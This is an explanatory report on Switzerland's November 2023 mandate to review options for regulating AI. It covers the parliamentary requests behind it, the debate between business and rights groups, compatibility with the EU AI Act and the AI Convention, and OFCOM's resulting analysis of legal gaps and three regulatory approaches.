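# Switzerland's November 2023 mandate to examine options for regulating AI

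## What the Federal Council ordered on 22 November 2023

On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, ordered the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC) to prepare by the end of 2024 an overview of ways to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The options had to build on existing Swiss law and be compatible with the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the AI Convention. Negotiators were still working on both. Switzerland is not in the EU, but it belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states.

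The Federal Council's seven members decide as a body, and each heads one department. Albert Rösti headed DETEC, which includes the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German). OFCOM ran the secretariat for the AI work.

An overview is an early and modest step in Swiss lawmaking. Officials describe the options, and the Federal Council picks one. If it wants a new law, officials draft a bill, which the Federal Council sends to the cantons, the parties and interest groups for comment. Parliament receives the bill only after this consultation (*Vernehmlassung*). The process can be long. According to OFCOM's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the consultation on the draft that grew out of the mandate is due in spring 2027, more than three years after the mandate.

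### The terms

The Federal Council (2023) announced the order in a press release of about a page. DETEC had thirteen months to examine the options and had to involve every federal agency responsible for an area of law that AI affects. The terms put existing Swiss law first, so officials were to look for gaps in it before considering a new law.

The approaches also had to be compatible with the EU's AI Act and the AI Convention. The Federal Council called both texts relevant for Switzerland and expected them to be completed by spring 2024, with binding horizontal rules, meaning rules that apply to AI in every sector. Neither text could bind Switzerland by itself, since Switzerland is not in the EU and the AI Convention binds only states that ratify it. The Federal Council did not define "compatible". Officials seem to have read the word broadly, so that a Swiss rule could differ a good deal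 from an EU rule as long as a company could obey both. OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the report that fulfilled the mandate, includes approaches ranging from continuing to regulate sector by sector to passing a law modelled on the AI Act.

The Federal Council asked for a particular focus on fundamental rights and singled out no other value. OFCOM's later overview listed the protection of fundamental rights, expressly including economic freedom, alongside the objectives of strengthening Switzerland as a place for innovation and increasing public trust in AI. The press release had addressed economic matters only in general terms, expressing a wish to use AI's potential and calling for economic as well as legal clarifications.

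Officials also had to take account of technical standards, the detailed specifications that manufacturers often use to show that a product meets the law. Finally, they had to work out the financial and institutional implications of each approach, meaning roughly what it would cost and which authorities would have to carry it out.

The Federal Council planned to use all this to issue a concrete mandate for a regulatory proposal in 2025 and to settle which parts of the government would be responsible. The law firm Homburger misread this plan in a bulletin from the time, *Swiss Federal Council Launches AI Regulatory Regime Review*, which said that the government meant to issue the proposal itself in 2025.

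The Federal Council proposed no law on 22 November and did not say that Switzerland needed one. Rösti had gone further ten days earlier, when he told a Sunday newspaper that the country needed AI regulation, but the Council did not include that statement in its joint decision. OFCOM later described the outcome of the work as open. That is a fair description of the content, since one of the approaches in the overview involves no overarching AI rules. The procedure was a little less open, because the government already had a date in mind for commissioning a regulatory proposal and so presumably expected to want one.

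### Who received the order

Official texts differ on which departments the Federal Council commissioned. According to the press release, it instructed DETEC alone, but OFCOM was to lead the project together with the Europe Division of the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA). By September 2024 the wording had changed. A text on a meeting of the government's digital advisory board, reproduced in news.save.ch's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board*, says the Federal Council commissioned both DETEC and the FDFA. OFCOM used the same wording in the overview. The difference has little substance, because the Europe Division shared the lead from the start.

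The two offices also led the Interdepartmental Coordination Group on EU Digital Policy, the body of around 25 federal agencies through which the work ran. The choice of this group suggests that the government saw AI regulation largely as a question about Switzerland's relations with the EU. A small core team formed within the group, with people from OFCOM, the Federal Office of Justice, and the FDFA's Europe Division and Directorate of International Law.

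The Federal Council listed several other participants. The Plateforme Tripartite is OFCOM's forum on internet and AI governance, open to anyone interested. The Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence connects people who work on AI projects in the federal administration and has a hub for legal questions. The last participant listed was the administration's own working group on AI, which, as datenrecht.ch's *DETEC* noted, no longer existed. The error had no apparent effect, and the group does not appear in OFCOM's later account of the procedure.

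According to that account, outsiders had several chances to give their views during 2024. OFCOM reported on the work at meetings of the Plateforme Tripartite, where interested groups could present their positions. In May it discussed AI regulation with the government's Economic Policy Commission, in cooperation with the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. Rösti invited experts from business, universities and civil society on 11 September, and federal officials met representatives of the cantonal governments on 26 September. None of these meetings was a consultation in the Swiss legal sense, which requires a draft to comment on.

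OFCOM also chose to limit the overview to federal law, leaving out cantonal and communal law. The overview does not cover education, infrastructure, security or sustainability. It describes developments up to autumn 2024 and is dated 12 February 2025, about six weeks after the deadline.

### Why November 2023

The press release says almost nothing about the timing. The obvious background is ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released a year earlier. *KI in der Schweiz* (2023), which the business federation economiesuisse published two weeks after the mandate, gave as a possible explanation that such programs had shown a broad public for the first time what AI could do, and that politicians had taken more notice as a result. Homburger likewise saw the Swiss order as part of a race among governments to catch up since ChatGPT's launch, and OFCOM opened the overview with the same thought. The Federal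 Council did not mention ChatGPT on 22 November, however, and the international calendar better explains why the order came that month, since the public excitement had already lasted a year.

The EU's AI Act was close to completion but in trouble. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By the summer of 2023 the member states and the European Parliament had each settled their positions and were negotiating a final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Earlier that year the Federal Council had told the Swiss parliament that it expected the talks to end in late 2023 or early 2024, in a reply reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*.

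Negotiations on the EU's AI Act stalled on 10 November over foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications such as ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for these models, as Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) recounts. On 18 November, four days before the Swiss decision, the three governments circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They argued that the risks lie in the uses of AI and not in the technology, and they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, with penalties only after repeated breaches. The European Parliament insisted on putting rules into the law. Officials from the member states had scheduled meetings on the subject for 21 and 23 November, and a further round on 27 November brought no progress, according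 to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The most disputed part of the Act was therefore still unsettled when the Federal Council asked for compatibility with it.

The talks in Strasbourg were calmer but no closer to finishing. The Council of Europe had begun studying whether a treaty on AI was feasible in 2019, and its Committee on Artificial Intelligence had been drafting one since 2022. The committee's chair, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, was also deputy director of OFCOM, according to The Swiss Times' *Switzerland analyzes the European AI regulation* (2024). OFCOM had to assess Swiss options against the treaty, and with Schneider leading the negotiations, it was probably among the administrations best informed about the draft.

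Much of the treaty was still open to negotiation. According to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023), delegates at the October session still disagreed about how to define AI, about exemptions for national security, and about whether the treaty should cover private companies as well as public authorities. The drafting group had set aside the afternoon of 22 November for a possible extra meeting online. The *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023) shows that delegates in December were discussing whether states should be able to opt out of the rules for companies, and whether the treaty should oblige states to achieve results or only to take measures towards them. These questions mattered to Swiss officials because the answers would determine how much new law ratification might require.

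The forecast of spring 2024 was right. In the same week of March 2024, the European Parliament passed the AI Act and Schneider's committee finished the Convention, both in Strasbourg.

| | AI Act | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | Proposal of 21 April 2021 | Feasibility study from 2019, drafting from 2022 |
| Negotiators agreed on a text | 9 December 2023 | 14 March 2024 |
| Formal adoption | European Parliament, 13 March 2024; Council of the EU, 21 May 2024 | Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, 17 May 2024 |
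| Opening for signature | Not applicable | 5 September 2024 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | Not yet in force in October 2026 |

Given these dates, the Swiss deadline looks sensible. Officials could begin with Swiss law and other countries' rules while the negotiators finished, and then had more than half a year to work with the adopted texts.

Most of the AI Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* also records a June 2026 amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the system is part of a product. To enter into force, the Convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework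 Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Switzerland signed the Convention on 27 March 2025.

### What Switzerland already had

The Federal Council had looked at the question once before. It set up an interdepartmental working group on AI in 2018, which reported in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. According to OFCOM's summary, the group thought Switzerland was well placed and the general legal framework was sufficient in principle for the challenges of the time. The group also saw a considerable need for clarification and action in certain areas of application, which people who cite the report as reassurance tend to leave out.

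No general AI law followed. The authorities changed a sector's rules where it needed new ones, and otherwise relied on general statutes. One such statute was the new Data Protection Act, in force since 1 September 2023. In a statement of 9 November 2023, reproduced by the legal research service Omnilex, the federal data protection commissioner said the act applied directly to AI that processes personal data. He added that the federal administration was evaluating approaches to AI regulation until the end of 2024. Officials had evidently started this work, with the same deadline, at least 13 days before the Federal Council formally ordered it.

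The measures the government adopted after the 2019 report were for its own use. In 2020 it issued seven guidelines on AI as a frame of reference for the federal administration, and in 2022 it created the competence network that later appeared in the mandate. When Meret Schneider, a member of parliament, asked about the guidelines, the Federal Council replied that they applied only to the federal administration and that it could not judge whether private companies followed them. Slides from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) quote this answer.

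## Who wanted AI rules in 2023 and who did not

Politicians from several Swiss parties were pressing the government to look into AI regulation well before November 2023. Members of parliament on the left worried mostly about discrimination and about automated decisions that nobody could check, while liberals wanted legal certainty for companies. The business federation economiesuisse opposed an AI law altogether, but Albert Rösti, whose department was about to receive the mandate, said publicly that Switzerland needed regulation.

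### Requests in parliament

Members of the Swiss parliament can demand a bill or another measure through a motion, which binds the Federal Council once both chambers accept it. They can request an examination or a report through a postulate, which needs the support of only one chamber. They can also request information through interpellations and questions, which the Federal Council has to answer. The main requests on AI before the mandate all came from the National Council, the larger chamber.

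| Date | Request | Author | Demand | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2021 | Postulate 21.4406 | Min Li Marti, Social Democrats | Report on where automated decision systems and AI need regulation | Federal Council proposed rejection in February 2022; no vote by spring 2023 |
| 16 December 2021 | Motion 21.4508 | Marionna Schlatter, Greens | Public register of the federal administration's automated decision systems | Still waiting for a vote after the autumn session of 2023 |
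| 17 March 2022 | Motion 22.3298 | Meret Schneider, Greens | Programme to monitor and anticipate progress in AI | Federal Council proposed rejection; still pending in February 2024 |
| 15 December 2022 | Question 22.1074 | Jörg Mäder, Green Liberals | Effects of ChatGPT and similar general-purpose systems | Answered by spring 2023 |
| 16 March 2023 | Postulate 23.3201 | Marcel Dobler, FDP (Liberals) | Examination of gaps and uncertainties in the law on AI | Federal Council pointed to its own planned analysis; no vote by spring 2023 |
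| Mid-2023 | Interpellation 23.3930 | Damien Cottier, FDP (Liberals) | Information on the legal framework and the effect of European rules | Answered on 30 August 2023 |

In slides from about spring 2023, *KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, Marti listed the first five and their status at the time.

Her own postulate was the broadest of the early requests. She asked who was responsible when an automated system made a harmful forecast or recommendation, whether Switzerland needed a national ethics commission, and where public bodies such as law enforcement already used these systems without a sufficient legal basis. According to datenrecht.ch's *Postulate Marti (21.4406)*, she argued that biased models or training data could lead to discriminatory decisions, and cited Amazon's system for job applications as an example. She also argued that people often could not tell that a system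 was being used on them, by whom or for what purpose.

The Federal Council turned her down on 16 February 2022. Relying on the 2019 report, it saw no need for a new general legal framework and thought existing law could usually deal with questions about AI, with selective changes where it could not. It also listed much work already in progress, including an analysis of AI in finance, and said it would prepare a further report. It concluded that a mandate from parliament was unnecessary.

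Schlatter's motion was narrower and more practical. The register she wanted would have shown each system's purpose, how it worked, who had developed it and the results of any impact assessment. The administration already kept a list of its AI projects, but in September 2022 Marti asked when it would be complete and whether it would cover the projects' origin, functioning and risks. The National Council did not reach the motion in autumn 2023, according to digitalswitzerland's *Rückblick Herbstsession Nationalrat* (2023). digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation, had taken no position on the motion.

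Schneider wanted the government to anticipate advances in AI. Some of her colleagues shared this interest. During the summer session of 2022, members of the National Council developed a monitoring proposal with researchers, officials and business representatives, which Reatch's *Monitoring von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* sets out. The Federal Council nevertheless proposed rejecting Schneider's motion. By February 2024, Gerhard Andrey, another Green, had taken over the motion, which was still listed in the Bundesversammlung's *Ergänzung zur Tagesordnung* (2024).

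Mäder filed his question two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He asked how general-purpose AI systems would affect the state, society and schools, and whether Switzerland should give these systems special attention in the Council of Europe's negotiations. In March 2023 other members asked about chatbots that give false answers, AI in health care, and disinformation.

Dobler applied these concerns to the law as a whole, asking where legislation and legal practice had gaps and whether current practice was enough to reassure an uncertain public. He proposed that, if necessary, experts from business, science and non-governmental organisations draw up a strategy, and that the government set priorities and a timetable for legislation. Dobler was also vice-president of digitalswitzerland. The organisation explained his postulate in English and favoured selective changes to existing laws. He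 and Marti asked for fairly similar reports but probably hoped for different conclusions.

### The analysis the government had already announced

Cottier's interpellation drew the most informative answer. He asked whether the government planned a specific legal framework for AI or considered current law sufficient, and whether Switzerland would have to adapt to the EU's rules or seek to have its own rules recognised as equivalent. The Federal Council replied on 30 August 2023, twelve weeks before the mandate.

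The Federal Council argued that the effects of AI depended heavily on context, so it had regulated particular areas. It had ordered a draft law on large communication platforms and was using a consultation on copyright to find out whether generative AI needed rules. The consequences of following the AI Act would need detailed analysis, which could begin only once the EU had a final text. The Federal Council then referred to its reply to Dobler, which had announced a political analysis by existing federal bodies. According to datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Cottier (23.3930)*, these bodies would identify the need for action and the options by the end of 2024. The options would cover individual sectors "and, if necessary," all sectors together.

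The mandate of 22 November therefore formalised work that the government had announced months earlier, with the same deadline. The August answer already included the coordination group on EU digital policy, the Plateforme Tripartite, the Competence Network for AI and every federal agency responsible for an affected area of law. In November the Federal Council mainly added the requirement that the options be compatible with the AI Act and the AI Convention, the focus on fundamental rights, and the plan to commission a concrete proposal in 2025. In August it had treated adaptation to the AI Act as something it might consider later.

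The sequence of events suggests that parliament influenced the Federal Council, but how much is unclear. In February 2022 the Council told Marti that Switzerland needed no new general legal framework for the time being. By August 2023, after many more requests, it had set a date for working out where Switzerland needed to act and what the options were. The law firm Härting summarised the replies to Dobler and to Balthasar Glättli, a Green who had asked about shortcomings in legislation and enforcement. The firm also reports that the government expected to give clear answers on the need for action by 2024, as a basis for debate in parliament and in public.

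ChatGPT appeared and the AI Act moved towards completion in the same period, and either could have changed the government's mind without pressure from parliament. The press release on the mandate does not mention parliament. Schlatter's and Schneider's motions were both still waiting for a vote on 22 November, so neither obliged the government to act. The Federal Council may also have found it convenient to announce its own analysis, since it could then tell members that it was already dealing with their requests. It had answered Marti in much the same way. Parliament probably got the government to announce the work publicly, and perhaps to set a date, but there is little evidence that parliament caused the work itself.

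Glättli declared himself partly satisfied with the answer he received, according to the Bundesversammlung's *Ergänzung zur Tagesordnung vom Freitag, 29. September 2023* (2023). So did Olivier Feller, a Liberal who had asked about banning certain AI platforms, and Andrey, who had asked about legal certainty as an advantage for Swiss business.

### The case for relying on existing law

economiesuisse argued in its December 2023 paper that Swiss statutes mostly set out principles and do not single out a technology, so that AI is already "von der ganzen Rechtsordnung erfasst" (covered by the entire legal order). A company that competes unfairly breaks the law on unfair competition whether or not it uses AI to do so. Someone who makes an insulting deepfake, a fabricated image or recording of a real person, can violate that person's personality rights. Courts could work out the details case by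 case, and parliament could fill any gap that remained.

economiesuisse also thought it was too early to legislate. It expected an AI law on the EU model to be out of date by the time it took effect, and to weigh especially on small and medium-sized companies. Other countries would use AI's potential if Switzerland did not. The federation took the variety of requests in parliament as further evidence against a quick, comprehensive law. This last argument is weak, since people can disagree about which rules they want and still be right that some are necessary.

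Its preferred model was the Swiss legislation on distributed ledger technology (DLT), the technology behind blockchains. Parliament amended several existing laws instead of writing a separate blockchain law, to increase legal certainty, remove obstacles to new applications and limit new risks. digitalswitzerland also favoured this approach and credited the legislation with keeping Switzerland among the leading locations for blockchain companies. The model had some appeal on the left as well, as Andrey referred to it in a question about legal certainty. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because much of the DLT legislation helped companies that wanted to use the technology, whereas Marti was concerned about people who might not know that an AI system was assessing them.

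economiesuisse did not claim that Swiss law had no gaps. It used the example of a robot mower that cuts down the neighbour's flowers. The neighbour wants compensation from the owner, who in turn wants it from the manufacturer, and the answer may depend on whether the machine had a defective part or simply made a bad decision. The federation considered it unclear whether an AI system counts as software under the Product Liability Act, and wanted Swiss legislators to look seriously at the weaknesses the EU was addressing in its own liability rules. It also praised Dobler's request for a review of the law. Its opposition was to a general AI law, then, and not to examining the question.

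economiesuisse cited the federal data protection commissioner (EDÖB), but his statement of 9 November 2023, *Geltendes Datenschutzgesetz ist auf KI direkt anwendbar*, only partly supports this position. He made the narrower point that existing data protection law applies directly to AI. Under that law, he said, manufacturers, providers and users of AI had to disclose the purpose, functioning and data sources of any AI-based processing of personal data. People talking to a language model had a right to know that it was a machine and whether its provider would reuse what they typed. High-risk processing required an impact assessment, and the law prohibited blanket real-time facial recognition and the scoring of people's conduct.

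These substantial duties are evidence that Switzerland already regulated AI in 2023. But the commissioner expressly left open whether a general AI rule should supplement or replace the sector-by-sector approach. He said companies had to obey the Data Protection Act whatever the government decided. The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) later found that Swiss law as a whole also applied fully to AI, but would need changes if Switzerland ratified the AI Convention.

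### The case for binding protection

People who wanted new rules could accept that existing law applied to AI and still think it protected too few people. Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights organisation, had a position on regulating automated decisions by February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Position of the Digital Society on the Regulation of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Sommer, Geppert and colleagues, 2023) presented it in English a year later. A revised version, *Positionspapier zur Regulierung von automatisierten Entscheidungssystemen* (Sommer, Lünenburger and colleagues, 2024), followed in September 2024. AlgorithmWatch CH, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, launched a public appeal on discrimination by AI, also in 2024.

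These groups preferred the term "automated decision systems". Müller (2022), of AlgorithmWatch CH, used it for a whole social and technical system, from the design of data collection to the final automated action. Marti's party, SP Schweiz, followed them in its *Positionspapier Regulierung von KI Systemen* (2024), which covers systems that make decisions, recommendations or predictions. One of economiesuisse's main objections is that nobody can define AI precisely enough to regulate it. A law about automated decisions could avoid much of that problem because it would not depend on which technology produced the decision. However, it would have to deal with many simple programs that nobody regards as AI.

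Discrimination was the most serious point of disagreement. economiesuisse accepted that AI trained on unrepresentative data can reinforce prejudice, but held that Swiss law already offers remedies. The constitution prohibits discrimination, specific statutes protect women and people with disabilities, and unjustified unequal treatment in concluding a contract can violate personality rights. But the federation also said that the constitutional ban is aimed mainly at the state and at private parties carrying out state tasks. Protection between private parties is mostly indirect and, economiesuisse acknowledged, not absolute. A rejected job applicant would therefore often have less legal protection than someone dealing with a public authority.

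economiesuisse added that humans are biased too, and that a well-trained system can be fairer than a person or even reveal a pattern of unequal treatment in past decisions. This is a good reason not to ban such systems. It does less to answer Marti, because outsiders need some information about a system before they can tell whether its developers trained it well.

Both economiesuisse and the Federal Council responded to the complaint about opacity by citing the new Data Protection Act. Under the Act, companies must tell people about a decision that rests exclusively on automated processing and has legal consequences for them or affects them considerably. Those people can ask for a human to review it. economiesuisse gave the example of a bank that sets individual customers' mortgage rates entirely by computer. Because the duty covers only exclusively automated decisions, it arguably falls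 away if a bank employee approves the computer's proposal, even if the employee almost never disagrees with it. Marti's request went further than this provision, because she had asked about forecasts and recommendations as well as decisions.

The Federal Council's answer on the energy sector gave her side some support. Andrey had asked in March 2023 how the authorities kept track of AI in the energy supply. According to Härting, the Council did not share his worries about regulation and left it to energy companies to weigh benefits and risks. But the Council admitted that it had no overview of the AI systems the industry used and very limited powers to demand one. It is hard to be confident that existing law works well in a sector where the authorities do not know which systems companies use.

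### Staying close to the EU

Fewer people seem to have argued in 2023 that Switzerland should simply follow the EU. economiesuisse reported that some requests in parliament favoured taking the EU's rules as a guide. The economic reasoning is clearest in motion 21.3676, summarised by Härting, which concerned European digital policy in general. Its author warned that by waiting and watching, Switzerland risked losing touch with digital markets and becoming too dependent on the EU. The motion called for a Swiss position on the EU's plans, clear responsibilities within the government and active involvement while the EU was still writing its rules. It argued for Swiss influence on those rules on grounds of sovereignty as well as market access.

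The Federal Council replied that adopting EU legislation, with adaptations where appropriate, could put Switzerland in a good starting position. It saw no need to act yet because the EU had not got far enough with its legislation. That was a reasonable answer to whether Switzerland should copy the EU's law, but it did not really address the motion's point, since Switzerland could influence the EU's rules only before they were finished.

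economiesuisse took the opposite view of competitiveness. It thought that Switzerland would be more attractive to companies with flexible rules of its own. Swiss companies selling into the EU would still have to follow the AI Act there, so the advantage would go mainly to those serving the Swiss market or customers outside Europe. How much market access was at stake was one of the things the overview would have to establish.

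People who wanted strong protection also did not necessarily want the EU's rules. Marti pointed out in 2021 that even systems the European Commission placed in a lower risk class, such as deepfakes, could be highly problematic. A Swiss copy of the AI Act might have disappointed both her and economiesuisse.

### Rösti's interview

Rösti combined arguments from both sides when he told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* on 12 November 2023 that Switzerland needed AI regulation and a kind of appeals body but must not hinder innovation. He could imagine adopting the EU's rules, a notable remark from a member of the Swiss People's Party, which generally opposes taking over EU law. He quickly qualified it: "But, to tell the truth, this is a global issue", in the wording of Swissinfo's *Switzerland needs AI regulation, says communications minister*. He also thought the United Nations could play a role.

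Unlike Marti, Rösti worried mainly about disinformation. Earlier that month he had attended the first international summit on AI safety, in the United Kingdom, where he said all the participants considered disinformation the greatest danger. He was also the minister responsible for the media, and he feared that journalists would find it even harder to establish the truth. The Federal Council was discussing how to respond, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Councillor Rösti* (2023). Neither economiesuisse nor Dobler had asked for an appeals body, which would presumably have let people complain about AI.

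Rösti also said his department would give the Federal Council an assessment by the middle of 2024. That would have left officials only a few months to study the finished European texts. Ten days later the Federal Council gave them until the end of 2024 and did not mention an appeals body.

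## What the commissioned analysis found on the disputed points

The officials who carried out the mandate found that Swiss law applies to AI in full but has gaps, mainly in transparency, risk assessment and supervision. They also found that copying the EU's AI Act would help Swiss exporters only if the EU agreed to recognise the result. The legal findings are fairly solid for a first look, but the economic ones rest on very little data.

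### How officials made the overview

The overview is based on four pieces of work. The longest is a 184-page legal analysis by the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz), *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). OFCOM (BAKOM in German) surveyed federal agencies and reported their answers in *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024). OFCOM also studied AI rules in 20 countries and assessed the consequences for the economy and for relations with the EU.

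OFCOM's 2024 country study compared the content, scope, status and supervision of AI rules in 20 countries on six continents and found no dominant model. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred rules for individual sectors, while Brazil, Canada, South Korea and the EU had chosen rules for all sectors. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for private companies. Few countries outside the EU had any binding law specific to AI. OFCOM stressed that all 20 countries recognised a need for action. This is weak evidence that Switzerland needs to act, because six of the countries are EU members that share the AI Act, and others may have legal gaps that Switzerland does not.

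The economic assessment had the least evidence behind it. OFCOM found no reliable figures on the Swiss AI market and could not collect any within the limits of the project. Very few companies answered its questionnaire on the AI Act, probably because the Act was too new for anyone to have experience of it. In meetings, companies tended to criticise full adoption of the Act. Some also asked the government to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from or go beyond the EU's. OFCOM could not identify a common view among Swiss businesses.

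### The three approaches

OFCOM described three possible approaches, each of which includes the previous one and goes further.

The most cautious option is to continue regulating AI sector by sector. Agencies would change the rules in their own fields where they saw a need, and Switzerland would not ratify the AI Convention. OFCOM expected this to cost the least and to leave companies plenty of freedom. It also expected agencies to find different answers to shared problems, such as how to make AI systems' decisions traceable.

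Switzerland could instead ratify the AI Convention, with either minimum or more extensive implementation. With minimum implementation, most duties would fall on the state. Measures could include a public register of the AI systems that authorities use, which is roughly what Marionna Schlatter's motion demanded in 2021. Only a limited group of private companies would have to assess the risks and impacts of their systems. Existing supervisory authorities could investigate, but probably not issue binding decisions or penalties.

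More extensive implementation would give companies duties similar to the state's. OFCOM suggested that the register could include private systems, that an authority might have to confirm risk assessments, and that supervisors could impose penalties. Parliament could also strengthen protection against discrimination by private parties. However extensive the implementation, ratification would need parliament's approval, and citizens could demand a referendum.

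The most far-reaching approach combines ratification with comprehensive product rules modelled on the AI Act, probably in a separate law. Switzerland would sort AI systems into the same risk classes as the EU and impose corresponding duties on their suppliers and users. OFCOM thought this would bring Switzerland's level of AI regulation close to that of an EU member state.

OFCOM examined neither a general Swiss AI law without the Convention nor EU-style product rules without it. People who opposed the Convention but wanted some rules for all sectors would have found no approach to support.

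### Is existing law enough?

The Bundesamt für Justiz measured Swiss law mainly against the AI Convention. The Convention obliges states to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. Its principles include human dignity, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and data protection. States must also provide legal remedies and a way to assess risks. They must examine whether they need bans or moratoria on particular uses of AI, but the Convention itself bans none. It excludes national defence and, with exceptions, research and development, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security.

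The office sorted the main provisions into three groups, by how far Swiss law already met them:

| Article of the AI Convention | Subject | Swiss law in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Democratic processes and the rule of law | Appears sufficient |
| 19 | Public consultation on important AI questions | Appears sufficient |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Does not go far enough |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Does not go far enough |
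| 14 | Legal remedies | Does not go far enough |
| 15 | Procedural safeguards | Does not go far enough |
| 16 | Managing risks and impacts | Covers only isolated aspects |
| 26 | Effective supervision | Covers only isolated aspects |

Articles 16 and 26 would require the most new law. The Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment for some processing of personal data, but no Swiss law requires one for AI systems in general. Article 26 requires supervisors who work independently of government and parliament and have enough powers, expertise and resources. Switzerland has several independent supervisors, including the data protection commissioner, but none whose remit covers everything in the Convention. Parliament would have to extend the remit of existing authorities or create a new authority.

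These results gave some support to both sides of the 2023 debate. The Bundesamt für Justiz agreed with economiesuisse that existing law already covers AI. It found that the general clauses of civil liability law let courts reach fair results in individual cases. It also found criminal law generally suitable. Enforcement was the harder problem, and a new criminal statute would not necessarily solve it, for instance when an offender hides abroad or nobody can reconstruct why a system caused harm.

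OFCOM found a gap in transparency close to the one Min Li Marti had complained about. It suggested that, even under minimum implementation, the duty to inform people about fully automated decisions should extend to partly automated ones, such as those an employee merely approves. OFCOM also described Swiss law on discrimination by private parties as fragmentary, which supports Marti's side on the most serious point of disagreement.

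The Convention does not cover some questions. The Product Liability Act needs modernising anyway, as economiesuisse had suspected. Copyright is less settled, because Swiss courts have not yet decided whether developers need permission to train AI on protected works. The legislator may have to act whatever the courts decide. If developers need permission, Switzerland has to make sure they can still build AI systems on reasonable terms. If they do not need it, Switzerland has to consider what authors and artists should get.

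The legal analysis has two main limitations. The Bundesamt für Justiz had little time and did not examine all of federal law, so it called most of its results provisional. It also judged the need for new law mainly on the assumption that Switzerland would ratify the Convention. A critic could object that Swiss law is not defective just because it falls short of a treaty Switzerland has not ratified. The office argued that the Convention reflects the main problems that states recognise internationally, so it works as a checklist whether or not Switzerland joins. This seems reasonable, but it does not show how often the gaps harm people in Switzerland.

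### The survey of federal agencies

OFCOM also sent its questionnaire to 66 agencies that apply the law in their sectors, between 11 and 28 March 2024, and 41 replied. According to OFCOM, 80% of respondents thought that a purely sectoral approach was not enough and that an overarching one made sense. That is about 33 agencies, or half of those asked.

Some agencies favoured a common approach because they doubted that every sector could adapt its rules in time if each worked alone. Others feared contradictory rules or thought that a common approach would make better use of scarce expertise. The agencies named overlapping problems, especially transparency, data protection and discrimination, but weighted them differently depending on their sector. They still wanted each sector to handle the problems specific to it.

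The survey is good evidence that many specialists in the administration saw limits to the existing approach. It cannot show that the law has gaps, and it gives little information about which rules the agencies wanted. Respondents could only call the sectoral approach sufficient or insufficient. They used their own definitions of AI, and the Federal Archives' answer counted as much as the Federal Office of Energy's. The federal offices that deal with racism and with equality for people with disabilities did not reply, although discrimination was one of the main topics.

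Most agencies were also only beginning to think about AI. The energy office was reviewing how its sector used AI, after the Federal Council admitted in 2023 that it had no overview. Such agencies may have preferred common rules partly because they were unsure what rules their own sectors needed.

OFCOM concluded that its analyses consistently showed a need to regulate AI in Switzerland, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. The legal analysis supports that conclusion for transparency, risk assessment and supervision, but the survey and the country study mostly show that officials and foreign governments shared the concern.

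### What "compatible" can mean

The Federal Council had not defined "compatible", and the AI Convention and the AI Act differ so much that the word can hardly mean the same thing for both.

The Convention sets out what ratifying states must protect but leaves them wide discretion over how. It generally gives individuals no rights that they could enforce directly in a Swiss court. It applies directly to public authorities. For private companies, a state must address the risks in a way consistent with the Convention's purpose and declare how it intends to do so. According to the Federal Office of Justice, the Convention would apply to private parties in Switzerland only where fundamental rights also have effect between them, for example through a statute that bans a form of discrimination. OFCOM added that voluntary commitments by companies would not be enough.

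The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as some forms of scoring people by their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet strict requirements on risk management, data quality and documentation before selling them. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and most other systems have no duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

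Switzerland has no obligation to adopt any of this, but the Act can still apply to Swiss companies. It applies when they put AI systems on the EU market, or when people in the EU use the output of a system run in Switzerland. The Bundesamt für Justiz gave the example of a Swiss company that sends AI-written texts to its EU customers.

Compatibility could therefore mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, it means that a company can obey both Swiss and EU rules. Almost any Swiss approach would satisfy this, but the lawyers found one possible conflict. A Swiss provider of high-risk AI must appoint a representative in the EU, who has to give the authorities there information on request. If the representative hands over information held in Switzerland without permission, this might breach the Swiss ban on performing official acts for a foreign state.

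Compatibility in a stronger sense means that Swiss law protects people as well as the other text does, but by its own means. This suits the Convention, which requires protection but leaves the method open. Compatibility in the strictest sense means that Swiss product rules are equivalent to the EU's, so the EU can accept a Swiss assessment in place of its own. Swiss exporters would need this kind of compatibility to avoid a second assessment.

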